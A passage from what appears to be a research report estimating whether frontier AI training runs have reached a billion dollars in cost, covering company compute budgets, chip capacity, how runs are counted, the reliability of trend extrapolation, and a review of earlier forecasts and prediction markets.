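However, $40 billion is too high for this purpose. It assumes a full year of spending at the third-quarter rate, while the models Anthropic had released by December 2026 came mostly from earlier, smaller budgets. Denain and Wu's one-quarter lag would match models released in 2026 with spending from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic spent about $21 billion in that period ($18.8 billion from the filing plus the estimated $2.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025). At a research share of 60 per cent, about $12.7 billion of that was for research compute.

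Estimating OpenAI's compute spending over the same period takes more guesswork. If that spending has grown steadily, tripling each year, and comes to $50 billion for 2026, then OpenAI spent about $38 billion in the twelve months to September. If half of that went to research and half to serving users, as in 2025, it spent about $19 billion on research compute.

The $2 billion is also the combined cost of all the year's final runs, and the question is about the largest. OpenAI's largest in 2024 was probably GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took 63 per cent of the compute that went into GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o combined. Its share is smaller once o3 and Sora Turbo are included, and a reasonable guess is half of the total for all final runs.

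| Final runs' share of research compute | Anthropic: all final runs | Anthropic: largest run | OpenAI: all final runs | OpenAI: largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | $1.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

If final runs use a tenth of research compute, OpenAI's largest run cost an estimated just under a billion dollars, and Anthropic's a little over half that. Raising Anthropic's research share from 60 per cent to two thirds adds about a tenth to its figures. The estimates depend much more on the shares assumed for final runs and for the largest run, and the evidence for both comes mainly from one company in 2024.

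A billion-dollar run would take about 8 per cent of Anthropic's research compute and 5 per cent of OpenAI's. GPT-4.5 took around 5 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, if it accounted for half of the final runs. So OpenAI would have reached a billion dollars if it gave its largest model about the same share of a much bigger budget. But that share may have fallen, because experiments may have grown faster than final runs since 2024.

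The table gives costs at cloud prices because both companies rent nearly all their computing, and Anthropic's figures are on the high side. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about half of its third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic could therefore pay a billion dollars for a training run on short-term capacity that would cost well under a billion at the three-year rates in the 2024 study. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper dedicated data centres, so the premium may shrink.

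### Whether developers had enough chips

Chip counts provide a check that does not depend on how companies divide their budgets. At $2 an hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million H100-hours, about twice what training Grok 4 took. A 120-day run would need about 174,000 H100s, or newer chips with the same total performance. Epoch AI has estimated how many H100 equivalents each of the five largest developers was using at the end of 2025.

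| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share needed for a 120-day, billion-dollar run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 17% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 28% |

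The price of $2 per chip-hour looks about right. OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents during 2025, averaging around a million, or nearly 9 billion chip-hours over the year. A bill of $17 billion for those hours works out to a little under $2 each. Newer chips do the same work for less, though, so a billion dollars bought more computation in 2026 than in 2025.

All five developers could therefore have done a billion-dollar run in the first half of 2026 without giving up most of their other work. It would have been hardest for SpaceXAI, which would have needed more than a quarter of its chips for four months. But SpaceXAI also has the highest published training cost estimate so far, for Grok 4, and a successor would have had to cost only about twice as much to reach a billion dollars.

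Having enough chips for a billion-dollar run shows only that the run was possible, since a company could have used them for experiments or to serve customers instead. In 2024, OpenAI already had enough hardware for a larger run than GPT-4.5, but it used most of its research compute for things other than final training runs.

### What counts as one run

When Cottier and colleagues made their estimates, a final training run was fairly easy to identify. Nearly all the cost was in pre-training, when the model learns from a large body of text, and only a little further training came before release.

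One pre-trained model, the base model, can be the starting point for several products. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a base model and then $150 million on further training for each of three models released over a year. Training cost $600 million if we count only the most expensive continuous stretch, and $750 million if we count all the training behind one released model, including the base. It passes a billion dollars only if we count the whole family, which cost $1.05 billion.

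Denain and Wu define a final run as all the training that goes into one model, before and after the base model is complete, which gives $750 million in this example. When they add up a company's runs, they count a shared base model only once, which gives $1.05 billion. Their single-model definition most closely matches the 2024 study, because the study assigned one cost to each released model. But under that definition, a developer could produce a billion-dollar model by repeatedly adding training to an old one, without ever starting a run that large.

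Reinforcement learning makes the boundaries of a training run less clear. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can continue training for as long as the model improves and release versions along the way, so when to end the run is partly a business decision.

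Reinforcement learning also weakens the connection between training compute and cost, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If we compare the middle of each range with the middle of the range for pre-training, an operation in reinforcement learning costs about 2.3 times as much as one in pre-training using the first range, and about 7 times as much using the second. A model with half of its operations in reinforcement learning would then cost 1.6 or 4 times as much as one with the same training compute and no reinforcement learning. Estimates of a recent model's cost based on its total FLOP and the usual utilisation will therefore probably be too low.

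A newer and better model doesn't necessarily take more compute to train. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out a few months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but its estimated training compute, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was less than half of the older model's. People often say that GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published either figure, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. If GPT-5 did use less, one explanation would be that OpenAI put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model.

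A search for the first billion-dollar run could miss it by checking only the newest flagship model. The most expensive run could belong to an older model, or to an unannounced base model that a company uses only to train smaller ones. Such a base model would not count towards the 2024 projection.

### The answer for each kind of cost

Measured by acquisition cost, training runs had passed a billion dollars by Grok 4 at the latest. A billion dollars is now a small sum by the industry's standards. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a billion dollars pays for about 26 megawatts, including the buildings. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

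Development costs have almost certainly passed a billion dollars too. Anthropic's research compute for the twelve months to September 2026, about $12.7 billion before salaries, would have to be spread evenly over more than a dozen models for each to cost less than a billion. OpenAI may have passed a billion with GPT-4.5. It spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and four models made up most of what it released from that spending. GPT-4.5's total depends on how much of the general research is charged to it, and counting only the experiments done specifically for that model might give less than a billion.

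At cloud prices, a training run has probably cost a billion dollars by now, but nobody has shown that one has. The central estimate for OpenAI's largest run is about $1 billion, and four other developers had enough chips to exceed that, though only one of the five needs to have reached it. The main reason for doubt is that the OpenAI estimate assumes final runs still take 10 per cent of the company's research compute, as they did in 2024. If they now take 5 per cent, its largest run cost only about $500 million.

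By amortised cost, the measure in the 2024 projection, the answer is more likely no than yes. OpenAI's largest run would come to between $500 million and a billion dollars at the central estimate, depending on whether amortised cost is half the cloud price, as for older models, or equal to it, as for Grok 4. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google trained on its own chips, had an amortised cost of less than a sixth of its cloud price. At that ratio, a Google model would need a cloud price of more than $6 billion for its amortised cost to pass a billion.

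## How far can a straight line on a logarithmic scale be trusted?

A straight line can reasonably forecast training costs about four years ahead, but its margin of error is too wide to tell whether the largest run will cost slightly more or slightly less than a billion dollars. It is of little use twelve years ahead. The published interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, can make the forecast look more precise than it is, because it describes how fast costs grew on average in the past. The cost of any future model is much less certain.

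### What the regression assumes

Each model's cost deviates somewhat from the line that Cottier and colleagues fitted. The line and its interval are reliable if costs grow by the same factor every year, the deviations are independent and similar in size throughout, and the process behind the growth continues unchanged after the last data point. The cost data fit these assumptions only loosely.

The growth rate has probably not been constant. Training compute accounts for most of the growth in costs, and Epoch AI found signs that its growth slowed at the frontier around 2018, to about four times a year since then. Epoch AI also could not rule out that the overall compute trend had sped up. The record cost of a training run has grown unevenly too, so the growth rate depends on which record-setting runs one compares.

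| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2.4 |
| OpenAI Five (December 2019) | GPT-4 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Five | Grok 4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 2.9 |

These rates cover the same range as the published interval. The growth rate depends as much on the end date as on the start date. Poleg's chart has no clearly higher record up to July 2026, and measuring growth from GPT-4 to that month lowers the rate from 2.9 to about 2.1 times a year.

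The deviations are not independent either, because many of the estimates share inputs. Nineteen of the 41 models ran on Google's TPUs, and their cost estimates all use the same method of guessing what a TPU costs Google. That guess could be wrong by a factor of four, and an error would move all nineteen points together. Estimates for models trained on the same Nvidia chip also share that chip's price. These shared errors mean the 41 points contain less information than 41 independent measurements would. If they contained only as much as about 20, the interval for the growth rate would widen to roughly 1.8 to 3.2.

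The errors also vary in size. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer disclosed. An ordinary regression gives every point the same weight, so GPT-4, whose compute estimate has the lowest grade, counts as much as a model with a public training log.

The regression's data end in 2023, so it cannot show whether the process stayed the same afterward. At least one related trend has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can still raise the cost of their largest runs faster than that for a while by giving those runs a larger share of their chips, but the slowdown is a reason to doubt that costs kept growing at the same rate after 2023.

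### How the choice of models affects the slope

The study itself shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. The acquisition cost of a run's hardware is roughly proportional to the run's amortised cost divided by its length. Amortised costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and training times by 1.2, so acquisition costs should have doubled each year. But when Cottier and colleagues estimated acquisition costs directly, using 40 models, they found growth by a factor of 2.5 a year. They attribute the gap to the different models in each analysis.

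Leaving out the models trained on TPUs changes the slope and improves the fit. The date then explains 77 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, up from 58 per cent, and the 90 per cent interval for the growth rate becomes 2.4 to 3.7. The study's main estimate of 2.4 is at the bottom of that range. At 3.7, the largest run would cost $5.8 billion at the start of 2027. The better fit could mean that the TPU estimates are mostly noise or that Google's costs follow a different path. If Google's costs do differ, a single line for both groups describes neither very well.

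Selecting models by compute rank seems to distort the trend less. In a separate analysis of what drives training compute, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in slope between the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019. The slope also barely changed between the two versions of the cost study. But both checks use much the same data as the original estimates, so they can't reveal an error that affects the whole database.

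Missing models are harder to deal with. The developers that now spend the most also publish the least, so the missing runs are probably among the most expensive. Costs missing at random would only widen the interval, but a fit that included these developers' incomplete data from 2025 and 2026 would probably give a growth rate that is too low. The 2024 regression is less affected, because enough had leaked about GPT-4 to estimate its cost.

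### The slope and the next model

An interval for the slope covers only one source of uncertainty in a forecast. The height of the line is also uncertain, and individual models lie well above or below it. We can roughly estimate the size of each source from the published figures if we assume that the 41 models came out at an even pace between October 2015 and December 2023.

On that assumption, the deviations have a standard deviation of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, so a typical model costs about six times as much as the line predicts, or about a sixth as much. Errors in the cost estimates explain perhaps a fifth to a third of this variance. The rest comes from real differences in cost, as some frontier models cost far more than others of the same age.

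| What is uncertain on 1 January 2027 | 90 per cent range, either way |
|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, if only the growth rate since GPT-4 is uncertain | a factor of 2 |
| Height of the fitted line | a factor of 4.5 |
| Cost of one new frontier model | a factor of about 30 |

The billion-dollar forecast is about the most expensive model, so none of these ranges fits it exactly. The factor of 2 is too narrow because it applies only if GPT-4's cost is known and the record cost stays on a smooth curve. The factor of 30 is too wide because it applies to a frontier model picked at random, and the most expensive one will not be near the bottom of that range.

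Starting the extrapolation from GPT-4, the highest point in the data, is less of a problem than it looks, because GPT-4's cost was not unusually high for the most expensive frontier model. With this much scatter, the most expensive of ten frontier models would on average cost ten to sixteen times as much as a typical one, and GPT-4 cost only eight times as much as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. One could expect a similar gap in 2027 if frontier models still differ as much in cost.

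Starting from the highest estimate also introduces a subtler bias, because when every estimate contains some error, the highest is more likely than the others to be too high. Given the error range for GPU-trained models, the expected overestimate for GPT-4 is a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for it would move the projected date of the first billion-dollar run five or six months later. But the costs that developers reported for the two models with such figures suggest that the study's amortised estimates are too low. It is unclear which effect is larger.

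### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to estimate how far a trend forecast is likely to miss. They studied the falling costs of products such as transistors and solar panels, using a model in which each year's value builds on the last:

this year's logarithm = last year's logarithm + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, each year's value is the previous year's value plus the drift, which is the average yearly change, and a shock, which is a random amount that differs each year. The effect of a shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value and adds the drift. In a straight-line regression, an unusually expensive year has no effect on later years, so the forecast goes back to the line.

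The 2024 projection combines the two approaches. It starts from the latest record, as a random walk would, but takes its growth rate and interval from a regression. A pure random walk would instead estimate the drift as the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values because the yearly changes add up to the difference between them. The growth rates between record-holders in the table above were calculated this way, so they move a lot when one endpoint changes.

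Errors in the forecast come from two sources. Suppose the forecaster has m years of changes and is looking h years ahead, and the yearly shocks have variance K².

- The future shocks add up. After h years their total has a variance of h × K².
- The drift is an estimate from m changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that error every year, which multiplies it by h and its variance by h². This contributes K² × h²/m.

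The two are independent, so the variances add:

forecast variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

Most of the uncertainty in a short forecast comes from future shocks, but once the forecast covers a longer period than the data, most of it comes from error in the estimated growth rate. With eight years of data, that error accounts for about a third of the variance in a forecast 3.8 years ahead (the time from GPT-4 to the start of 2027) and 60 per cent in a forecast twelve years ahead.

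Farmer and Lafond add two corrections. Estimating K from the same few years of data multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.4 for eight years. Good years also tend to follow good years, so the shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. The table below is for a yearly spread K of 0.2 orders of magnitude and eight years of data, and shows one standard deviation as the factor by which to multiply or divide the forecast.

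| | 1 year ahead | 3.8 years ahead | 12 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 1.6 | 3.0 | 12 |
| With K estimated from the data | 1.8 | 3.6 | 20 |
| With correlated shocks as well | 1.8 | 5.2 | 52 |

The bottom row is approximate, because the formula for correlated shocks works well only with more than about thirty years of data.

Under the basic formula, the forecast of $1.1 billion for the start of 2027 has a one-standard-deviation range of about $370 million to $3.3 billion, which implies a 54 per cent probability that the largest run costs more than a billion dollars. Both corrections together widen the range to about $210 million to $5.8 billion, but the probability only falls to 53 per cent because the central forecast is so close to the threshold. These calculations treat GPT-4's $40 million cost as exact and use only evidence available in 2023.

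The result depends heavily on the yearly spread, which is assumed to be 0.2 orders of magnitude. That value is plausible given the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, among which faster progress went with larger shocks. They fitted this relationship in two ways. For a yearly change by a factor of 2.4, one fit gives a spread of 0.2 and the other gives 0.3. A spread of 0.3 would raise the factor after 3.8 years from 3 to 5.

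The record training costs suggest a larger spread. The four yearly changes in the record from 2019 to 2023 have a standard deviation of about 0.44 orders of magnitude, which would give a factor of 11 after 3.8 years. Four changes are too few for a good estimate, and the jump to GPT-4 accounts for most of the spread. But the record has moved in jumps like that, which a smooth curve through the points doesn't show.

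### How the method did on past technologies

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and forecast costs that were already known. Their data, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, covered 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer memory and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

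The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as big as the version with independent shocks allows. Assuming a moderately strong correlation between the shocks in neighbouring years made the predicted errors match the actual ones across all 20 years. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to get this match, so the size of the errors is less of an independent test than the way they grow. The correlation they estimated from the individual technologies was weaker and did not fit the errors as well.

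Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested, which suggests that the underlying growth rates were fairly stable. If the same is true of training costs, a forecaster should prefer the long-run rate of 2.4 times a year to a faster rate from a few recent years. At horizons beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but the evidence for this is thin because few technologies had long enough records.

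The study's selection of technologies probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The study kept only technologies whose cost fell significantly over their whole record, including the years it later forecast. This removed some cases in which an early decline stopped or reversed. The 13 technologies it dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period covered.

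A bigger difficulty is that Farmer and Lafond's data are unit costs, such as the price of a transistor or of a watt of solar capacity. The cost of a training run is the price of an operation multiplied by the number of operations. The price behaves like the costs in their data and has been falling, but spending has risen because developers have bought more and more operations. The number of operations is closer to an industry's output than to its prices. Farmer and Lafond write that production "seems more likely to deviate systematically from increasing exponentially", though they also cite earlier work in which exponential growth was a useful rough description of production for long periods.

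A price can also halve many times without anyone running short of money, but rising training costs require more money from investors or customers. For the spread of technologies, members of the same Oxford group now use curves that level off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that they were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The random walk's error bars are therefore best read as a minimum for training costs, because they allow for random shocks and a badly estimated growth rate but not for a systematic slowdown.

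### The case for simple trends

Despite these problems, a straight line is hard to beat over a few years. More elaborate methods need additional inputs, which the forecaster also has to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested two methods for forecasting the cost of a technology: Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost depends on how much of the product people have made so far. Wright's law has the more obvious economic rationale, since producers learn from experience, but it was only slightly more accurate. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

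Expert judgement has its own problems. Farmer and Lafond note that cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts may share the same information or have an interest in the outcome, and their past accuracy is hard to check. In AI, some of the people with the best information about future training runs are also raising money to pay for them. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside trend forecasts.

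The line has also done reasonably well since 2023. Extended from GPT-4 to July 2025, it was too low for Grok 4 by a factor of 1.6, which is within one standard deviation on the basic formula. A forecast that the record would stay at $40 million would have been too low by a factor of 12. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record grew by 2.4 times a year, the same rate the regression estimated from data ending a year and a half before Grok 4 came out. The costs are too uncertain for either comparison to be a strict test of the line.

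The critic's position is stronger for later years. A forecast from GPT-4 to the start of 2027 covers less than half as many years as the data behind it, and even a noticeable slowdown would keep the result within the error bars. If growth had dropped from 2.4 to 2.0 times a year immediately after GPT-4, the largest run at the start of 2027 would cost about half as much as projected. Over twelve years, the same slowdown would make the forecast nine times too high. The line reaches $1.5 trillion for a single training run in March 2035, with a one-standard-deviation range of about $120 billion to $18 trillion under the basic formula.

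## How have earlier forecasts of training costs fared?

Since 2018, some forecasts of training costs have been too high and others too low. Extending the fastest trend from 2018 gave costs for 2025 that were hundreds of times too high. Other forecasters mistook a slowdown in that trend for a plateau, and xAI passed their predicted costs for 2050 in 2025. Cottier made the closest forecast for 2025 by starting from a trend in early 2023 and adjusting it by judgement.

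### The 3.4-month doubling

The best-known early trend was in compute rather than dollars. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of prominent systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, with a best-fit doubling time of 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The researchers aimed for each estimate to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the total growth.

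They gave no figure for any future year. They thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was more confident, telling a US House committee that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years using only proven hardware technology (quoted in Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

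Growth in the compute used to train frontier models had almost stopped by 2021. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. The count depended partly on the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have kept the trend roughly on track. The post instead used hardware figures from DeepMind's later paper, which, after a reader's correction, gave 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the earlier estimate.

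Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Training compute doubled about every six months from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025. Meyer reports that in 2022 Sevilla and other researchers found a similar rate for the years since the early 2010s.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that GPT-3 was already below OpenAI's trend line when it was released. The table extends the line from that date with the same doubling time of 3.4 months.

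| Model | Compute on the trend line | Estimated compute | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (mid-2020) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | a factor of 5.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | a factor of 70 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | a factor of 900 |

GPT-4 came out near the end of Brockman's five years. Even if it used 31 times its estimated compute, the top of Epoch AI's error range, it would still be below the line.

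### Two forecasts that the money would run out

Carey accepted the 2018 trend and asked how long anyone could pay for it. The compute used in the largest experiment was rising tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the experiment's cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

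He then chose two ceilings. A private company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time left is:

years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise

This gives 3.7 to 4.6 years for a company and 4.9 to 6.0 for the government. Specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last ten years at most, until 2028.

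The trend did end, and Carey had stressed that his dates were upper limits. But it ended when the largest training runs cost roughly $10 million, a two-thousandth of his ceiling for a private company. Something other than the size of company budgets must have stopped it, so we can learn little from this about whether his ceilings were right.

At the growth rate he assumed, the exact ceiling hardly mattered, because raising it tenfold would have delayed the date when costs reached it by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the same change adds 2.6 years, and an extrapolation from GPT-4's amortised cost doesn't reach $20 billion until 2030. Slower growth therefore makes the date later and harder to predict.

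Lohn and Musser made a similar argument for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They estimated costs from Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson (about $13 billion) by May 2023, and as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would still reach US GDP by May 2027.

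Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, a figure they thought too high. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years if it had not already broken, which it had.

Their expectations about what would come next were less accurate. They thought growth in compute would probably slow rather than end abruptly, and it did. But they expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and narrower applications than on larger training runs. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months later, using nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

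They thought data traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of the time, used 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. By March 2025, xAI had 200,000 chips in one system.

Lohn and Musser's estimate for GPT-4 was surprisingly good. They expected training to take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million, which is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute and two and a half times the cost at cloud prices. Their accuracy was partly luck, because they assumed 17.5 trillion parameters and press reports later put GPT-4 at 1 to 1.8 trillion.

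Private budgets have grown a great deal since these forecasts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 per cent of US GDP. This doesn't break Carey's limit, which was for a single experiment, because the clusters train many models and also serve customers. But he expected only governments to spend sums on the scale of 1 per cent of GDP, and companies now spend about twice that share on AI infrastructure.

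### Forecasts of the cost in dollars

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that when Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 less likely. Grok 4's training cost of $490 million is about half her original figure. Cotra also expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model, and to cost two to eight times as much as the runs for released models. If a run for an unreleased model in 2025 cost twice as much as Grok 4's, her original forecast was about right, but outsiders can't check.

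Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which Cottier wrote a year before the larger study, contains several conflicting forecasts. Across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, costs had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. For 25 large-scale systems since late 2015, they had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold. A second method, based on the Nvidia chips that developers had actually used, also gave 0.2 for large systems, but from only six of them.

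These two rates could not both last because, as Cottier pointed out, the average system would soon cost more than the largest ones. Extended to 2030, the faster rate implied a cost of $500 million for an average notable system, while the slower rate implied $80 million for a large-scale one. Cottier thought the slow rate came mainly from how he had selected large systems, since a few extreme early cases such as AlphaGo Zero made later ones look less exceptional. Even so, he took it as evidence that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly than spending overall.

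He asked when a single training run would cost $233 billion, about 1 per cent of US GDP in 2021. Simple extrapolation at the faster growth rate, starting from a Google model that cost an estimated $3.3 million, gave 2032. His own best guess was 2040, based on the slower growth rate and his judgement that the largest run in 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

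The $380 million figure was too low for Grok 4 by a factor of only 1.3. Simple extrapolation would have given about $100 million for July 2025, too low by a factor of five. Cottier's forecast was therefore more accurate than his own trend line, mostly because it started from a higher cost rather than because he expected slower growth. Epoch AI's best guess also implies about $950 million at the start of 2027, close to the $1.1 billion in the 2024 projection. But by the start of 2030, the best guess reaches $3.8 billion, while the faster-growing 2024 projection reaches about $15 billion.

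Dario Amodei's forecast was much more aggressive. In August 2023, Meyer reports, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." These figures were far too high as forecasts of the cost of a final run. OpenAI's final runs for 2024 cost an estimated $480 million in total. A $10 billion run in 2025 would have cost more than either Anthropic's entire compute bill that year, $6.8 billion, or OpenAI's estimated research compute, about $8.5 billion.

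Amodei's forecast looks much more accurate if he meant the price of the hardware. GPT-4 had already been trained on chips that cost about $800 million, and xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion in 2025. It is unclear from the quotation which cost he meant, so the forecast is very hard to score.

Sevilla called Epoch AI's projection of $140 billion by 2030 a naive extrapolation. It implies that costs grow about threefold a year from GPT-4's $40 million. Grok 4 was close to that path in July 2025, but Poleg's chart shows no clearly more expensive run a year later. Starting from $490 million in July 2026, the cost of the largest run would have to grow fivefold a year to reach $140 billion at the start of 2030, or about 3.5-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2030. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues published two months after Meyer's article, the projected cost at the start of 2030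 would be one-ninth as high.

Meyer also mentions that Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. Lohn and Musser had put that point in 2026 or 2027. Heim's date is most of a decade later, mainly because researchers had by then found slower growth in compute.

### Tournaments and prediction markets

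The largest organised attempt to forecast training costs was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on global risks. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, from about 30 people. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar infers from their medians that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years until 2050, which implies about $300 million that year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost more than that to train. The experts did only a little better. According to Hadshar, their median for 2024 was $60 million, and they expected growth of 6 to 20 per cent a year.

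The teams gave several written reasons for such low figures. One team observed that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million. Another cited Carey's limit and noted that a training run that followed the 2018 trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Others expected a shortage of training text, cheaper computing or budget cuts at technology companies to hold spending down. These beliefs were reasonable in 2022, and the arguments against tenfold yearly growth were correct, but many forecasters went on to predict almost no growth. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two months before the tournament closed on 31 October 2022.

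In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 resolved questions from the tournament it ran. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result only modestly supports extrapolating training costs, which change quickly.

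Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters in an earlier contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus had overestimated progress in compute and underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But the compute questions covered measures such as chip performance per dollar and the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, so the results are only indirect evidence about spending per training run.

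Metaculus also has a question directly about costs, *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), but it has attracted only 25 forecasters. For the first year to resolve, their median was $128 million and the outcome was $178 million, inside the range of $60 million to $214 million that held the middle half of their forecast. When that year resolved, the medians for the next two years were $379 million and $873 million, and the median for the last year was at least $1 billion. The question's scale stops at $1 billion, so it doesn't show how far above that forecasters expected costs to go. In July 2025 the cost question's headline figure was $734 million, according to a listing beside a related question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021).

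The Manifold prediction market *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* comes closest to the question of a billion-dollar run by 2027. To resolve yes, it requires a disclosure or a reliable estimate by the end of 2026, and it accepts calculations by Epoch AI at market prices for chip time. It stood at 55 per cent in May 2026, but it had almost no traders, so this was barely more than one person's opinion. It is also partly a bet on disclosure, because an expensive run that its developer kept quiet about would not count.

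### How far off the forecasts were

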